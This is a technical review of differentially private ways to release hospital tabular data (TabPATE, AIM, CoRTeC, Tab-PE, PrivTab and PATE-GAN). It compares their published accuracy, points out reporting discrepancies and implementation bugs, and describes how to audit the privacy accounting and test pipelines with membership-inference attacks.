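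*Learning Privately with Labeled and Unlabeled Examples* (Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer, 2014) contains the theorem closest to the hospital's scheme, because its method also uses synthetic rows. The method turns private, unlabelled records into a differentially private synthetic table, uses that table to draw up a short list of candidate rules, and picks one using the labelled records. This works only if any two rules disagree on about the same share of synthetic rows as of real records.

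Synthetic rows can fail when they don't meet this requirement. Suppose 30% of the hospital's patients stay three, four or five days. The rules "readmitted if the stay is longer than two days" and "readmitted if the stay is longer than five days" give different predictions for those patients. If the hospital draws whole-day stays uniformly from 0 to 365, the two rules differ on only about 4 of 500 rows. The student therefore has very few rows from which to learn which rule is right, although the choice affects predictions for 30% of patients.

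Making a table that meets the requirement takes many private records. Beimel and colleagues need a number of labelled records proportional to V, but the number of unlabelled records they need also grows with the number of bits needed to describe each one. TabPATE doesn't guarantee that its rows meet the requirement, so only experiments can show how well its students predict.

### TabPATE on five small datasets

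Wahdany and colleagues tested TabPATE on five public datasets of 748 to 5,404 records each, using TabPFN for both teachers and students. They repeated each test with five random seeds and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

The most informative comparison is with PromptPATE, which uses the same kind of teachers and vote but labels real rows. Another baseline, Query-Time, keeps the teachers and answers each new query with a noisy vote until the privacy budget runs out, instead of publishing a table.

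The paper reports the results both as averages over the five datasets and for each dataset. The two versions should agree, and they do to within 0.6 percentage points for every method except TabPATE.

| Method | ε = 1, reported average | ε = 1, average of the five datasets | ε = 10, reported average | ε = 10, average of the five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPATE (real rows) | 61.3% | 61.2% | 68.6% | 68.0% |
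| Query-Time | 52.6% | 52.6% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| TabPATE, rows from column ranges | 55.6% | 62.0% | 71.2% | 64.5% |
| TabPATE, rows from DP means and variances | same entry | 58.2% | same entry | 64.3% |

Without privacy, TabPFN scores 76.7% in the reported average and 76.5% by dataset.

TabPATE's reported average of 71.2% at ε = 10 is higher than PromptPATE's, but averaging the results for individual datasets puts TabPATE 3.5 points behind. Choosing the better kind of synthetic rows for each dataset doesn't explain the difference, because that gives an average of only 69.6%. At ε = 1, the reported average is instead lower than both averages calculated from the individual datasets.

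The paper doesn't explain this. Its page at the machine-learning conference ICML has only the abstract, which mentions "competitive utility" without a figure. Shah and colleagues don't provide an independent check either, because their November 2026 paper describes TabPATE but leaves it out of the experiments. The figures for each dataset are the safer guide, since readers can at least recompute their averages.

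The discrepancy matters when the hospital chooses epsilon. Going from ε = 1 to ε = 10 gains 15.6 points in the reported averages, which might persuade the hospital to accept the much weaker guarantee. But the gain for rows from column ranges is only 2.5 points in the results by dataset, which would make ε = 1 clearly the better choice.

If the hospital accepts false alarms for 20% of the patients who won't be readmitted, a model with a balanced accuracy of 76.5% finds 73 of every 100 patients who will be readmitted. At 71.2% it finds 62, and at 64.5% it finds 49, compared with 20 for random guessing.

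The loss looks smaller when measured by ordinary accuracy. TabPATE's students averaged 78.3% accuracy at ε = 10, but always predicting the larger class would score about 75% on these datasets.

The individual results vary greatly:

| Dataset | No privacy | Real rows, ε = 1 | Column ranges, ε = 1 | Column ranges, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 65.0% | 62.7% | 55.1% | 55.0% |
| Credit-G | 67.2% | 50.9% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
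| Diabetes | 72.7% | 56.3% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| Phoneme | 88.0% | 68.5% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Wilt | 89.4% | 67.8% | 56.8% | 62.7% |

On Diabetes, the students did better than the non-private model. Some of this may be chance, because the non-private scores had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The labelled release may also have had a more even mix of labels than the real table, where about a third of people have diabetes. A student with a more even mix in its context predicts the rarer outcome more often, which tends to raise balanced accuracy.

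On Blood Transfusion and Credit-G, the students scored only 5 to 7 points above guessing, even at ε = 10. Both datasets are small, with 748 and 1,000 records, but Diabetes has only 768, so a small table doesn't always lead to a student that performs poorly.

### Larger tables

Wahdany and colleagues tested four more datasets at ε = 10. With these included, PromptPATE's results separate the loss into two parts. The first is the loss with real rows, which must come from the teachers, the vote or the number of labels. The second is the further gain or loss when the rows come from column ranges.

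| Dataset | Records | No privacy | Change with real rows | Further change with synthetic rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 748 | 65.0% | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 72.7% | −9.1 | +12.1 |
| Credit-G | 1,000 | 67.2% | −12.6 | +1.9 |
| Madelon | 2,600 | 90.7% | −36.8 | −1.0 |
| Wilt | 4,839 | 89.4% | +0.3 | −27.0 |
| Phoneme | 5,404 | 88.0% | −15.7 | +0.2 |
| Electricity | 38,474 | 85.8% | −10.0 | −2.0 |
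| Bank Marketing | 45,211 | 74.5% | −12.6 | +1.9 |
| Adult Income | 48,842 | 78.1% | −4.7 | +4.1 |

The average loss with real rows is about 12 points, and using synthetic rows instead increases it by less than 2 points. Synthetic rows did better than real ones on five of the nine datasets, and Wilt is the only one where they did more than 5 points worse. Rows from DP means and variances recovered nearly all of that loss on Wilt. For classification, random rows do much better than the theorems suggest. However, the comparison may overstate their performance, because PromptPATE's teachers may have had fewer records to learn from.

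The best case is Adult Income, where students scored 77.5% with rows from column ranges and 78.1% with rows from DP statistics, compared with 78.1% without privacy. Earlier PATE experiments with real unlabelled data also lost little accuracy on large datasets. Liu and colleagues cite an ordinary accuracy of 83.7% on Adult, against 85% without privacy, and 91.6% on photographs of house numbers, against 92.8%. They note that the earlier theory could not explain such results, because for noisy outcomes it guarantees nothing once the best rule is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

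Dataset size alone doesn't explain the good result on Adult Income. Electricity and Bank Marketing are nearly as large, but their students lost 12 and 11 points. A noisy vote probably predicts an outcome better when the outcome depends on a few broad patterns, such as income rising with education and age, than when it depends on fine detail.

The worst result is on Madelon, where accuracy falls from 90.7% to 52.9%. Madelon is an artificial dataset in which 480 of the 500 columns are noise. PromptPATE, which uses real rows, did little better at 53.9%. The most likely cause is that the teachers labelled rows poorly. If 50 teachers shared the 2,600 records, each would have to identify the useful columns from only 52 records. But a student trained on a few hundred labelled rows would have much the same problem even if every label were correct, so the teachers may not be the only cause.

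### When the outcome is a number

Synthetic rows increase error more when the student predicts a number. Across eight such datasets, the average error was 0.405 without privacy, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 1. At ε = 10, it rose to 0.605 with real rows, 0.759 with synthetic rows generated from DP means and variances, and 0.806 with synthetic rows generated from column ranges.

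Without privacy, the model removes 0.595 of the error of always predicting the mean. Students trained on real rows kept about two thirds of this improvement, while those trained on synthetic rows generated from column ranges kept only a third. Switching from real rows to these synthetic rows reduced accuracy as much as the teachers, the noise and the limited number of labels combined.

A plausible reason is that a classifier only has to find the boundary between two classes. If the boundary is roughly right, most patients get the correct label, even when few training rows resemble them. A model that predicts length of stay has to be accurate wherever there are patients, and few uniform rows may fall there. The lack of an agreement check for numerical labels may also contribute.

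### Where the accuracy is lost

Accuracy is first lost because each teacher trains on only a small part of the data, though the vote and the student's own training can make up for much of this loss. In the original PATE experiment on handwritten digits, the student came within 1.2 points of a model trained on all the images, which was 99.2% accurate. The student was also more accurate than the labels it was trained on, partly because it learned from thousands of real, unlabelled images as well. TabPATE's student lacks this advantage because its unlabelled rows are drawn from column ranges and contain no information about the patients.

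Noise in the vote does less harm than the share of wrong labels suggests, because the student can average over similar rows. As a rule of thumb, a label flipped at random with probability p is worth (1 − 2p)² of a clean one. In the earlier example with 50 teachers, 13% of the labels differed from the majority after the agreement check, at a total of ε = 9.7. By this rule, 100 such labels are worth about 55 clean ones. At ε = 1, the noise overturned even a unanimous vote 30% of the time, so 100 labels would be worth only 16 clean ones. In practice, flips are most common where the teachers disagree, which is where the student most needs reliable labels.

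The agreement check removes many of those rows, but it can also make the student less accurate. Suppose the teachers agree on "not readmitted" for stays under 4 days and on "readmitted" for stays over 12. If the hospital releases only those rows, the student has to guess where between 4 and 12 days the answer changes, and many patients may have stays in that range. Refusals can also leave the rarer outcome underrepresented. If a typical teacher has seen only two readmitted patients, even patients at high risk may rarely get 35 of 50 votes for "readmitted".

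The student also has far fewer labelled rows than a model trained on the original table. On Electricity, the non-private model could train on tens of thousands of labelled records. Labelling that many rows by vote would use up any reasonable privacy budget, and the hospital can't make up for the shortage by adding unlabelled rows. Wahdany and colleagues don't report how many labels their students received, so it is unclear how much of the loss on Electricity comes from having too few.

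A hospital can measure these losses on a public dataset that resembles its own, where repeated tests use no privacy budget. It would train five students:

1. on all the real records with their true outcomes;
2. on a random few hundred of those records, again with their true outcomes;
3. on the same few hundred records, labelled by the teachers' majority without noise;
4. on the labels that remain after the noise and the agreement check;
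5. on synthetic rows labelled in the same way as in step 4.

The drop in accuracy from each student to the next measures the loss from having few labels, small teachers, a noisy and selective vote, and synthetic rows, in that order. If small teachers cause most of the loss, better synthetic rows will not help much, and the hospital should try fewer teachers with more records each. If synthetic rows cause most of it, narrower column ranges or using part of the privacy budget for column statistics may help.

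## When another kind of private release does better

With 1,000 patients, the hospital can produce only about a hundred reliable labels, even at an epsilon near 8. It could instead use the same privacy budget to release tables of counts, a compressed summary of its records or a trained model. The best choice depends mainly on how many records the hospital has and what the recipient wants to do.

### Building a whole table from counts

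The most established alternative is a complete synthetic table, in which one DP method generates every column, including readmission. McKenna and colleagues published two of the leading methods, MST in 2021 and AIM in 2022, which both generate the table from noisy marginals.

Suppose the hospital sorts stays into six bands and counts how many patients in each band came back within 30 days and how many did not. This two-column marginal has 12 counts. Removing a patient changes only one of them, by 1, so the hospital uses privacy budget for the marginal only once, however many counts it contains.

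MST first adds noise to the distribution of each column. It then privately selects strongly related pairs of columns, just enough to connect all the columns, and adds noise to the marginal of each pair. Finally, it fits a probability model to the noisy marginals and draws rows from that model. AIM selects its marginals one at a time. After measuring each one with noise, it refits the model and privately picks a marginal that the model still fits badly to measure next.

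The hospital can draw as many rows as it likes, and the recipient can use them to predict any column from the others or to compute averages and cross-tabulations. A labelled release whose rows are drawn from column ranges supports neither use, because only its outcome column depends on the patients.

Counting also works well with a small privacy budget. Shah and colleagues give the noise on each count as √(r / 2ρ), where r is the number of marginals and ρ is the total privacy budget for them. In the earlier example, 100 labels used a budget of ρ = 1, or ε = 7.8. With the same budget, the hospital could measure readmission against each of its five features with noise of about 1.6 patients per count. At ε = 1, the noise rises to about 11 patients. If the 100 readmitted patients are spread evenly over six bands, each band holds about 17. The counts are then rough, but they can still show a large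 difference between short and long stays. At the same ε, the vote needed noise of 69 on counts that cannot exceed 50.

The drawback is that these five marginals describe each feature's relation to readmission separately. A teacher can use all the columns at once.

### CoRTeC publishes the counts

Nnona's CoRTeC uses a list of counts fixed in advance and publishes the noisy counts themselves. It sorts the records into groups by a public rule, such as age band. For each group, the file gives the number of records, the number with each outcome, and a histogram of every column for each outcome. It also gives the outcome rate in a few chosen subgroups. The histograms for readmitted patients and for everyone else describe different people, so publishing both sets uses no more of the privacy budget than publishing one.

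One group in a release from the Adult census table contained about 762 graduates who worked forty hours a week. The file listed the share earning over $50,000 as 74% for the married people in this group and 21% for the rest. A reviewer can check every such number before the file leaves the institution.

Anyone can then turn the counts into rows. The simplest decoder fits the same kind of probability model as AIM and draws rows from it. An optional selection step draws three times as many rows as needed and keeps a set that closely matches the counts. Nnona also had language models write the rows, but they added little beyond what they could infer from the column names. Most of the gain came from the selection step.

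The default settings don't suit a hospital with 1,000 patients. CoRTeC gives each outcome its own histograms only if both outcomes have at least 150 records, and the hospital has about 100 readmitted patients. Its histograms would therefore mix the two outcomes, and only the subgroup rates would connect features with readmission. The hospital could lower the minimum, but with five features, a single group and ε = 2, each histogram count would then have noise with a standard deviation of about 5, while ten age bands would hold about 10 readmitted patients each. With 50,000 patients, each band would hold about 500, with the same noise.

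### PriTabICL counts only what bears on the outcome

A general-purpose synthetic table uses much of its privacy budget on relations between features, such as age and blood pressure. PriTabICL, by Shah and colleagues, measures only the marginals that pair a feature with the outcome. The Adult dataset has 105 pairs of columns, 14 of which include the outcome. Compared with measuring all the pairs equally well, measuring only those 14 reduces the noise on each count by a factor of about 2.7.

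PriTabICL also uses part of the privacy budget to divide the private records into three clusters of similar people, then makes a synthetic table for each cluster. To predict a new case, it picks the nearest cluster and draws eight rows from that cluster's synthetic table, four with each outcome. It puts these rows in a language model's prompt as worked examples.

Shah and colleagues tested two versions on four datasets at ε = 1, 2 and 4. In 11 of the 12 settings, one of the two versions had the best F1 score among the private methods in the main comparison. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

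This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Half of the test cases were positive, so always predicting "positive" scores 0.667, and putting eight real records in the prompt scored only 0.716 to 0.740. On Adult, the better version's score fell from 0.704 to 0.689 as epsilon rose from 1 to 4, so the test is barely sensitive to privacy noise. The version that did best on the airline and diabetes datasets scored 7.6 points below the best private method on Adult.

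Focusing on the outcome seems more useful than clustering. At ε = 2 on Adult, measuring general marginals within the clusters, rather than marginals focused on the outcome, lowered F1 by 4.3 points. Removing the clusters raised F1 from 0.693 to 0.728, although that difference could be chance. Clusters clearly helped the same version only on a dataset of phishing websites.

### Tab-PE looks for patterns across many columns

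Suppose patients were readmitted exactly when they had an odd number of five risk factors, each present in half the patients independently of the others. Knowing any four of the factors would not help predict readmission. A marginal of all five factors and the outcome would show the pattern, but with ten bands per feature instead of two, such a marginal would have 200,000 counts, most of them zero before noise is added.

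*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) introduces Tab-PE, a method built for such patterns. It starts with random rows drawn from the column ranges, separately for each outcome. Each private record then votes for the synthetic row most similar to it. Tab-PE adds noise to the vote counts, favours the rows with the most votes, makes slightly altered copies of them and repeats the process, usually for 15 to 30 rounds. Each vote is based on whole records, so it can reflect a combination of many columns.

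In a test with the odd-number rule, five features, 50,000 records and ε = 1, students trained on Tab-PE's rows reached an AUC of 0.8. Students trained on tables from AIM and five other methods did no better than guessing. On Artificial Characters, a real dataset with ten classes, accuracy was 49% with Tab-PE, 23% with AIM and 81% with the private data.

Most familiar datasets don't contain such patterns. Tran and colleagues compared shallow decision trees, which can combine only a few columns, with deep ones. On Adult and Bank Marketing, the difference in accuracy was typically below one point. Tab-PE was about one point less accurate than AIM on datasets of this kind. A hospital could run the same comparison of trees on a public dataset that resembles its own.

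Small tables provide few votes. In Nnona's run of Tab-PE on Adult at ε = 2, the noise added to each synthetic row's vote count had a standard deviation of 11.3. Adult's 26,048 training records gave 1,000 synthetic rows an average of 26 votes each, whereas the hospital's 1,000 patients would give 100 rows an average of only 10. The published algorithm also treats the exact number of records in each class as public. The hospital would have to add noise to those numbers, but doing so made little difference in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

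### PATE-GAN uses the vote to train a generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a classifier that is trained to tell real rows from generated ones. *Deep Generative Models, Synthetic Tabular Data, and Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that teacher votes can replace DP-SGD in models that contain such a classifier. PATE-GAN, which Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar introduced in 2019, uses teacher votes in this way.

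In PATE-GAN, each teacher learns from its own part of the private records to recognise real rows. The teachers then vote, with noise added, on whether each generated row looks real. A student classifier learns from these votes, and the generator learns to produce rows that the student accepts. Because the teachers judge the whole row, rather than voting on its outcome as in TabPATE, the recipient gets a complete table with realistic features.

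The generator needs feedback throughout its training, and every vote uses some of the privacy budget. Tran and colleagues say that GANs do worse than methods based on marginals. Nnona left PATE-GAN out of the experiments after a large benchmark had excluded GANs because they performed poorly elsewhere. Errors in published PATE-GAN code are another reason for caution.

### How close the complete tables come to real data

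Nnona compared several of these methods at ε = 2. Each method produced 1,000 rows, and three common classifiers trained on those rows predicted outcomes for real people. The table gives the classifiers' average AUC on one split of each dataset. NHANES is a US health survey, and the task is to predict a blood-sugar level typical of diabetes.

| Source of the 1,000 rows | Adult (26,048 private records) | Bank Marketing (36,168) | NHANES (2,999) |
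|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.877 | 0.864 | 0.760 |
| AIM | 0.875 | 0.823 | 0.709 |
| CoRTeC | 0.870 | 0.841 | 0.721 |
| Tab-PE | 0.839 | not tested | 0.727 |
| MST | 0.803 | not tested | 0.699 |

CoRTeC's result on Adult held up over three splits, with each classifier coming within 0.02 AUC of one trained on the same number of real records. But 1,000 rows is a modest standard, and classifiers trained on 4,000 real records averaged 0.894 AUC. Nnona didn't test whether drawing more than 1,000 synthetic rows would match that.

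The ranking on NHANES is unstable. Over three splits, CoRTeC averaged 0.745 and AIM 0.704 with 1,000 rows, but with 300 rows AIM did better, averaging 0.728 to CoRTeC's 0.712.

The differences are larger for descriptive statistics. In Adult, 1.6% of CoRTeC's rows would have to move to another band to match the distribution of an average column, compared with 2.9% of AIM's and 19.6% of Tab-PE's. AIM did best on pairs of columns, at 7.2%, followed by CoRTeC at 8.1% and Tab-PE at 35%. Tab-PE's rows can therefore train a useful classifier even though they describe the population poorly.

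### Why the published results disagree

These scores conflict with the comparison in TabPATE. Wahdany and colleagues made synthetic tables with AIM or MST and used them as the context for TabPFN. Balanced accuracy was 50.0% or 50.3% on four of their five datasets, at both ε = 1 and ε = 10, and reached 60.2% on the fifth, Phoneme. Their labelled releases beat these tables on every dataset.

The results don't fit the explanation that the tables were too small. Diabetes has 768 records and eight features, and the test at ε = 10 gave exactly 50.0% in every run. NHANES has more records and nine features, and Nnona tested it at a smaller epsilon and delta. By the accounting used above, a count measured with the whole budget would have noise of about 0.1% of the table's size in both cases. Yet AIM's students on NHANES came close to those trained on real records. Even at ε = 0.5, with about four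 times as much noise, they averaged 0.69 with 300 rows.

The choice of score may explain part of the conflict. Balanced accuracy depends on the cut-off at which a student predicts "yes", usually a probability of 50%, whereas AUC depends only on how the student ranks people. If only 14% of people have the condition, as in NHANES, a student can rank them fairly well but still give everyone a probability below 50%, which makes its balanced accuracy exactly 50%. Nnona avoided this problem by using AUC. The cut-off could plausibly explain the results on Wilt, which has one rare class, but it is a less plausible explanation for Diabetes, where about a third of people have the disease.

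Faulty software is another possibility. Nnona found that the AIM and MST versions in one popular library, smartnoise-synth, lowered students' AUC by 0.15 to 0.17 on Adult. A defect in the sampling code scrambled the relations between columns but left each column correct on its own, so checking columns one at a time would not reveal it. In another failure, the fitting procedure broke down and returned an almost uniform table. The students then had an AUC of 0.50, and 43% of the synthetic people had diabetes instead of 14%. Wahdany and colleagues don't say which code they used, so readers can't tell from the paper whether either fault affected their results.

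Their near-chance scores are therefore weak evidence against synthetic tables for small datasets. The scores also help to locate the suspected copying error in the paper. The average scores for DP-SGD and DP-TabICL, a method that releases noisy averages of groups of records, match those for the synthetic tables, but only the synthetic tables have results by dataset that support these figures. The real scores of the other two methods may therefore be missing.

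Of the studies compared here, only TabPATE tests a labelled release and a complete synthetic table on the same records at the same epsilon, and only on the five small datasets. Shah and colleagues left TabPATE out because it has no public code and uses a different kind of model. Nnona compared methods that generate complete tables, as did Tran and colleagues.

TabPATE and Nnona's study both use the Adult and Bank Marketing datasets, so their results can be roughly compared. The next table shows how much of the improvement over guessing remains under each private method. For TabPATE, the full improvement is what TabPFN achieves without privacy, measured in balanced accuracy. For the other two, it is what classifiers trained on 4,000 real records achieve, measured in AUC.

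| Dataset | TabPATE, rows from column ranges, ε = 10 | AIM, ε = 2 | CoRTeC, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 98% | 95% | 94% |
| Bank Marketing | 56% | 84% | 89% |

The two scores can't be compared directly, and the studies used different student models and splits. Still, the complete tables did about as well on Adult and much better on Bank Marketing, with a far stronger privacy guarantee. AIM or CoRTeC is the better starting point for tens of thousands of records, but it's unclear from the evidence which method to choose for about a thousand.

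### Releases without rows

A recipient who only wants predictions may not need a table. PrivTab, by Alrawajfeh and colleagues, is a tabular foundation model that turns the private records into a noisy summary that the hospital can share.

PrivTab converts each record and its label into a list of numbers, then adds up the records' contributions in 128 slots, each of which weights the records differently. It limits the size of every contribution, so replacing one patient can change the totals by at most a fixed amount, whatever the size of the table. Gaussian noise added to the totals hides that change. PrivTab repeats this step three times, and the noisy totals from each round determine what it collects in the next. Its developers trained it on millions of simulated tables with the same kind of noise, so it learned to make predictions from noisy summaries.

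Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested PrivTab on 33 datasets against two models trained with DP-SGD-style methods, a logistic regression and a small neural network. PrivTab was the most accurate at the stronger privacy levels, up to about ε = 1.6 at δ = 0.00001, and the neural network matched its accuracy only under weaker privacy. PrivTab's lead over the neural network was largest on small datasets, which makes it attractive for a hospital with 1,000 patients.

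Making a summary took about 10 milliseconds, while the other models needed minutes of training. Over the whole benchmark, PrivTab used 30 seconds of GPU time, the neural network about 130 hours, and the logistic regression about 400 hours.

These results don't account for all the privacy loss, because the main benchmark scaled the columns with exact statistics from the private records. A smaller test on five datasets protected the scaling as well, and PrivTab still had the highest overall rating of the three models. Alrawajfeh and colleagues did not compare PrivTab with TabPATE, AIM or CoRTeC.

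The summary works only with PrivTab and only for the outcome it was made for. It cannot be used to predict a numeric outcome, and its privacy guarantee assumes one row per patient, which is a problem when patients have repeated hospital stays. The summary could also replace a single teacher trained with DP-SGD as the labelling model, which would remove the limit of a hundred labels, but the accuracy of students trained on PrivTab's labels has not been tested.

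A model trained with DP-SGD is more flexible. The hospital can choose a model that predicts numbers, and can protect all of a patient's rows together more easily than with PrivTab. It also gains more from a large table or a weak privacy setting. However, tuning the model uses part of the privacy budget. Alrawajfeh and colleagues measured privacy with μ and used half of it to choose the learning rate. Because the squares of μ add up, this left 87% of μ for the final training run.

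The hospital could also run a query service like the Query-Time baseline in TabPATE. Each answer uses as much of the privacy budget as a label, so with the 50 teachers of the earlier example, the service would have to stop after 100 answers at ε = 7.8. The recipient would also have to send its own patients' data to the hospital.

Query-Time was less accurate on average than labelled releases, possibly because each of its noisy answers is final, whereas a student can average over many noisy labels. It did better on Wilt at ε = 10, scoring 72.1% compared with 62.7%, probably because the teachers voted on real rows instead of random ones.

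### Choosing a release

Each vote covers only one outcome, so the total ε rises with the number of outcomes. If the hospital wanted 100 labels each for readmission, death and infection, the total would rise from ε = 7.8 to 14.8. A complete synthetic table already includes all three outcomes, although each further column leaves less budget for the others.

| Outcomes to predict | Private records | Descriptive statistics needed | Recipient needs rows | First choice |
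|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | about 1,000 | no | no | PrivTab |
| One | about 1,000 | no | yes | labelled release or AIM, whichever does better on a similar public dataset |
| One | tens of thousands | no | no | PrivTab for a small epsilon, a DP-SGD model for a larger one |
| One | tens of thousands | no | yes | AIM or CoRTeC |
| One that depends on many columns together | tens of thousands | no | yes | Tab-PE |
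| Several | several thousand or more | yes or no | yes | AIM |
| None or one | several thousand or more | yes | no | CoRTeC's file of counts |
| None or several | about 1,000 | yes | no | a few noisy counts, chosen in advance |

The record counts are rough, because published tests cover few datasets between 1,000 and 20,000 records. PrivTab cannot be used for a numerical outcome, and the tests of AIM, CoRTeC and Tab-PE described here all involved predicting classes.

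The hospital can also combine releases, publishing counts at ε = 1 for researchers who want to describe the patients and a PrivTab summary at ε = 1 for those who want to predict readmission. The total is then ε = 2.

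## Checking a release before sharing it

The privacy proof for a release assumes that the hospital counted every use of its records and that its software does what the proof describes. The hospital should check this count first, because later tests can't correct a wrong epsilon. It should then test the code, and finally attack the whole pipeline as an outsider would.

### What counts against the budget

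Choosing a setting by its results on the private records uses privacy budget. In TabPATE's tests with numerical outcomes, column statistics received a much larger share of epsilon for California Housing and Wine Quality than for the other six datasets, and Wahdany and colleagues don't say how they chose these shares. If they tried several on the same data and kept the best, the true epsilon for those two datasets is higher than the stated 10. These two datasets account for just over half of the average improvement from column statistics, so tuning may explain part of that improvement. The paper also doesn't report the number of teachers, which could have been tuned in the same way.

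Choosing the best of several releases also weakens privacy in a way that is easy to miss. In *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) followed the original developers' method of scoring PATE-GAN. They trained it five times, drew five tables each time, and gave each classifier its best score over the 25 tables. If a hospital picked its release this way, with ε = 1 for each training run, the five runs would add up to ε = 5 for the training records. The patients in the test set would have no privacy guarantee, because the choice depends on their exact records.

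Alrawajfeh and colleagues counted tuning towards the privacy budget for the models they compared with PrivTab. They chose each model's broad design using eight other datasets, which used none of the budget. No single learning rate worked reliably on every dataset, so they chose only the learning rate using the private records. They trained each candidate under DP on some of the records, scored it on the rest with added noise, and counted the whole search towards the budget.

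The next item is the largest number of rows that any patient contributes, which Nnona's software for CoRTeC requires the user to declare. The hospital shouldn't take this number from its own table, because the maximum may come from a single patient. It can instead set a limit of, say, three stays per patient and drop any beyond that.

Multiplying ε by the number of rows a person has gives that person's full privacy guarantee only when δ is zero. With Gaussian noise, the privacy parameter ρ grows with the square of that number. If a patient's three stays go to three different teachers, the patient can change three votes on every synthetic row. For 100 labels, ρ is then 9 instead of 1, and ε rises from 7.8 to 29.4 at the same δ. If all three stays go to one teacher, ε stays at 7.8.

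The hospital also needs a list of everything it has already released about the same patients. It should record both ρ and ε for each release, because adding the ρ values gives a tighter total. For two releases of 100 labels, the total is ρ = 2, which converts to ε = 11.6, while adding their epsilons gives 15.6. If the hospital once published exact statistics about these patients, no finite epsilon covers all its releases together, but the new release still adds no more privacy loss than its own guarantee allows.

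CoRTeC's file gives the epsilon, the sensitivity and the composition rule for every number it contains. A labelled release could include a similar sheet listing the number of teachers, the threshold, both noise levels, how many rows the hospital checked and labelled, and where the column ranges came from. A reviewer could then recompute epsilon by hand.

### Six faulty versions of PATE-GAN

Ganev and colleagues examined six public implementations of PATE-GAN, which trains a generator with noisy teacher votes. Three came from members of the original team, and the others from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and the OpenDP project. All six leaked more than their stated ε = 1 allows. They found 19 privacy violations and five other bugs. The table lists the violations by type, with a simple test for each.

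| Violation | Implementations affected | A test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Column limits come straight from the private records | 4 | Change the largest value in a column and see whether the output range moves |
| Teachers share records | 4 | Log which records each teacher receives |
| Wrong kind of noise, or too little | 3 | Run the vote many times on fixed counts and measure the spread |
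| Errors in the running total of privacy loss | 3 | Compare the total with a hand calculation |
| No teacher ensemble at all | 2 | Count the models that read private records |
| Errors in how δ sets the noise | 2 | Halve δ and check that the noise grows as the formula predicts |
| Exact outcome counts reach the generator | 1 | Change one outcome and see whether the number of synthetic rows per class changes |

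Some of these faults are small coding errors. One version used Python's caret (^) to raise a number to a power, but in Python the caret means bitwise XOR. In another version, an indexing error gave every teacher the last teacher's records and left the rest of the table unused. A third exposed every teacher to all the records over the course of training.

None of the six public versions reproduced the published accuracy. Measured as AUC above the 0.5 of random guessing, they fell short by 25 to 77% on average. When Ganev and colleagues gave the first version's generator the exact outcome counts from the training data, that version came within about 3% of the published accuracy. On a credit dataset where only 0.17% of records are positive, the counts raised its AUC from 0.50 to 0.88. The published accuracy seems to have depended on information that the privacy budget didn't cover. A hospital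 that trimmed its labelled release to match its true readmission rate would also be using information outside its privacy budget.

Two versions of PATE-GAN kept the teachers' records separate and overestimated their privacy loss, yet still leaked too much. Ganev and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a difference between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and the original PATE's, in which case even code without bugs would not prevent the excess leakage.

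The faults were reported to the developers in June 2024, and none had been fixed by February 2025. Two of the affected libraries each had more than 4,500 downloads a month. By contrast, a 2026 audit cited by Nnona found that the measured privacy loss of MST and AIM in the dpmm library was close to the stated loss.

### How an audit measures epsilon

To measure the leak, Ganev and colleagues ran each generator 1,000 times on a table that included a target record and 1,000 times on the same table without it. An attacker then tried to tell the two sets of outputs apart. In one test, the table held four identical records of zeros and the target was a record of ones. In the other, the table held real medical data and the target was an unusual record chosen using short trial attacks.

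The attacker's error rates give a lower limit on the true epsilon, because a small epsilon makes a low error rate impossible. The limit also depends on the number of runs. The audit kept 400 outputs of each kind for the final test. If the attacker makes no mistakes on them, the auditor can be confident only that each error rate is below about 0.9%, which gives a lower limit of ε = 4.7.

No result of this audit could therefore contradict a claim of ε = 10. By the same formula, contradicting it would take about 81,000 flawless runs of each kind. A stricter privacy setting is easier to test as well as safer, since contradicting a claim of ε = 2 would take only about 30 flawless runs of each kind.

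### PrivTab's machine-checked proof

The privacy guarantee depends on how much one record can change the totals in PrivTab's 128 slots. Each of PrivTab's three rounds, or layers, computes these totals in H parallel copies, called heads. A record contributes a vector of length at most 1 to each slot in each head, so replacing one patient's record can move each total by at most 2, and all the totals in a layer together by at most 2√(128H), however many patients there are.

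Alrawajfeh and colleagues used Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to write out this bound and the rule that adds up the privacy loss of successive layers. The check rules out a mathematical error in either one.

The proof doesn't establish that the running program matches the mathematics. People still have to compare the two and check the random numbers, because a computer stores them with limited precision. Ganev and colleagues mention that other researchers found weaknesses of this kind in MST and AIM. The proof also assumes that each patient has one row and that any scaling of the columns has its own protection.

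Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested the code itself. One test confirmed that every step before the noisy sum handles each row separately. Another searched for the pair of neighbouring tables whose totals differ most and compared the difference with the bound. They also drew many noisy summaries from such pairs and checked that the best possible test could not tell the two tables' summaries apart more easily than the theory predicts. The results agreed with the intended noise at every privacy level.

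TabPATE has no public code, so a hospital would have to write its own version and should test it in the same way. The most important test is to remove one record and confirm that exactly one teacher's context changes.

### Attacking the whole pipeline

An attack on complete releases can reveal a leak in a step that nobody thought to include in the privacy accounting. The auditor makes many shadow releases, half from tables with a target patient and half from tables without, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Each shadow release must go through every step, including the column statistics, the division among teachers and the agreement check.

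In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) test an attacker who sees the entire synthetic table and counts how many rows match the target on various random groups of columns. They used 1,000 shadow generators for each target, then tested the attack on 1,000 more generators, half trained on the actual table and half on the same table with the target swapped for a random outsider. The result measures the target's risk in that table.

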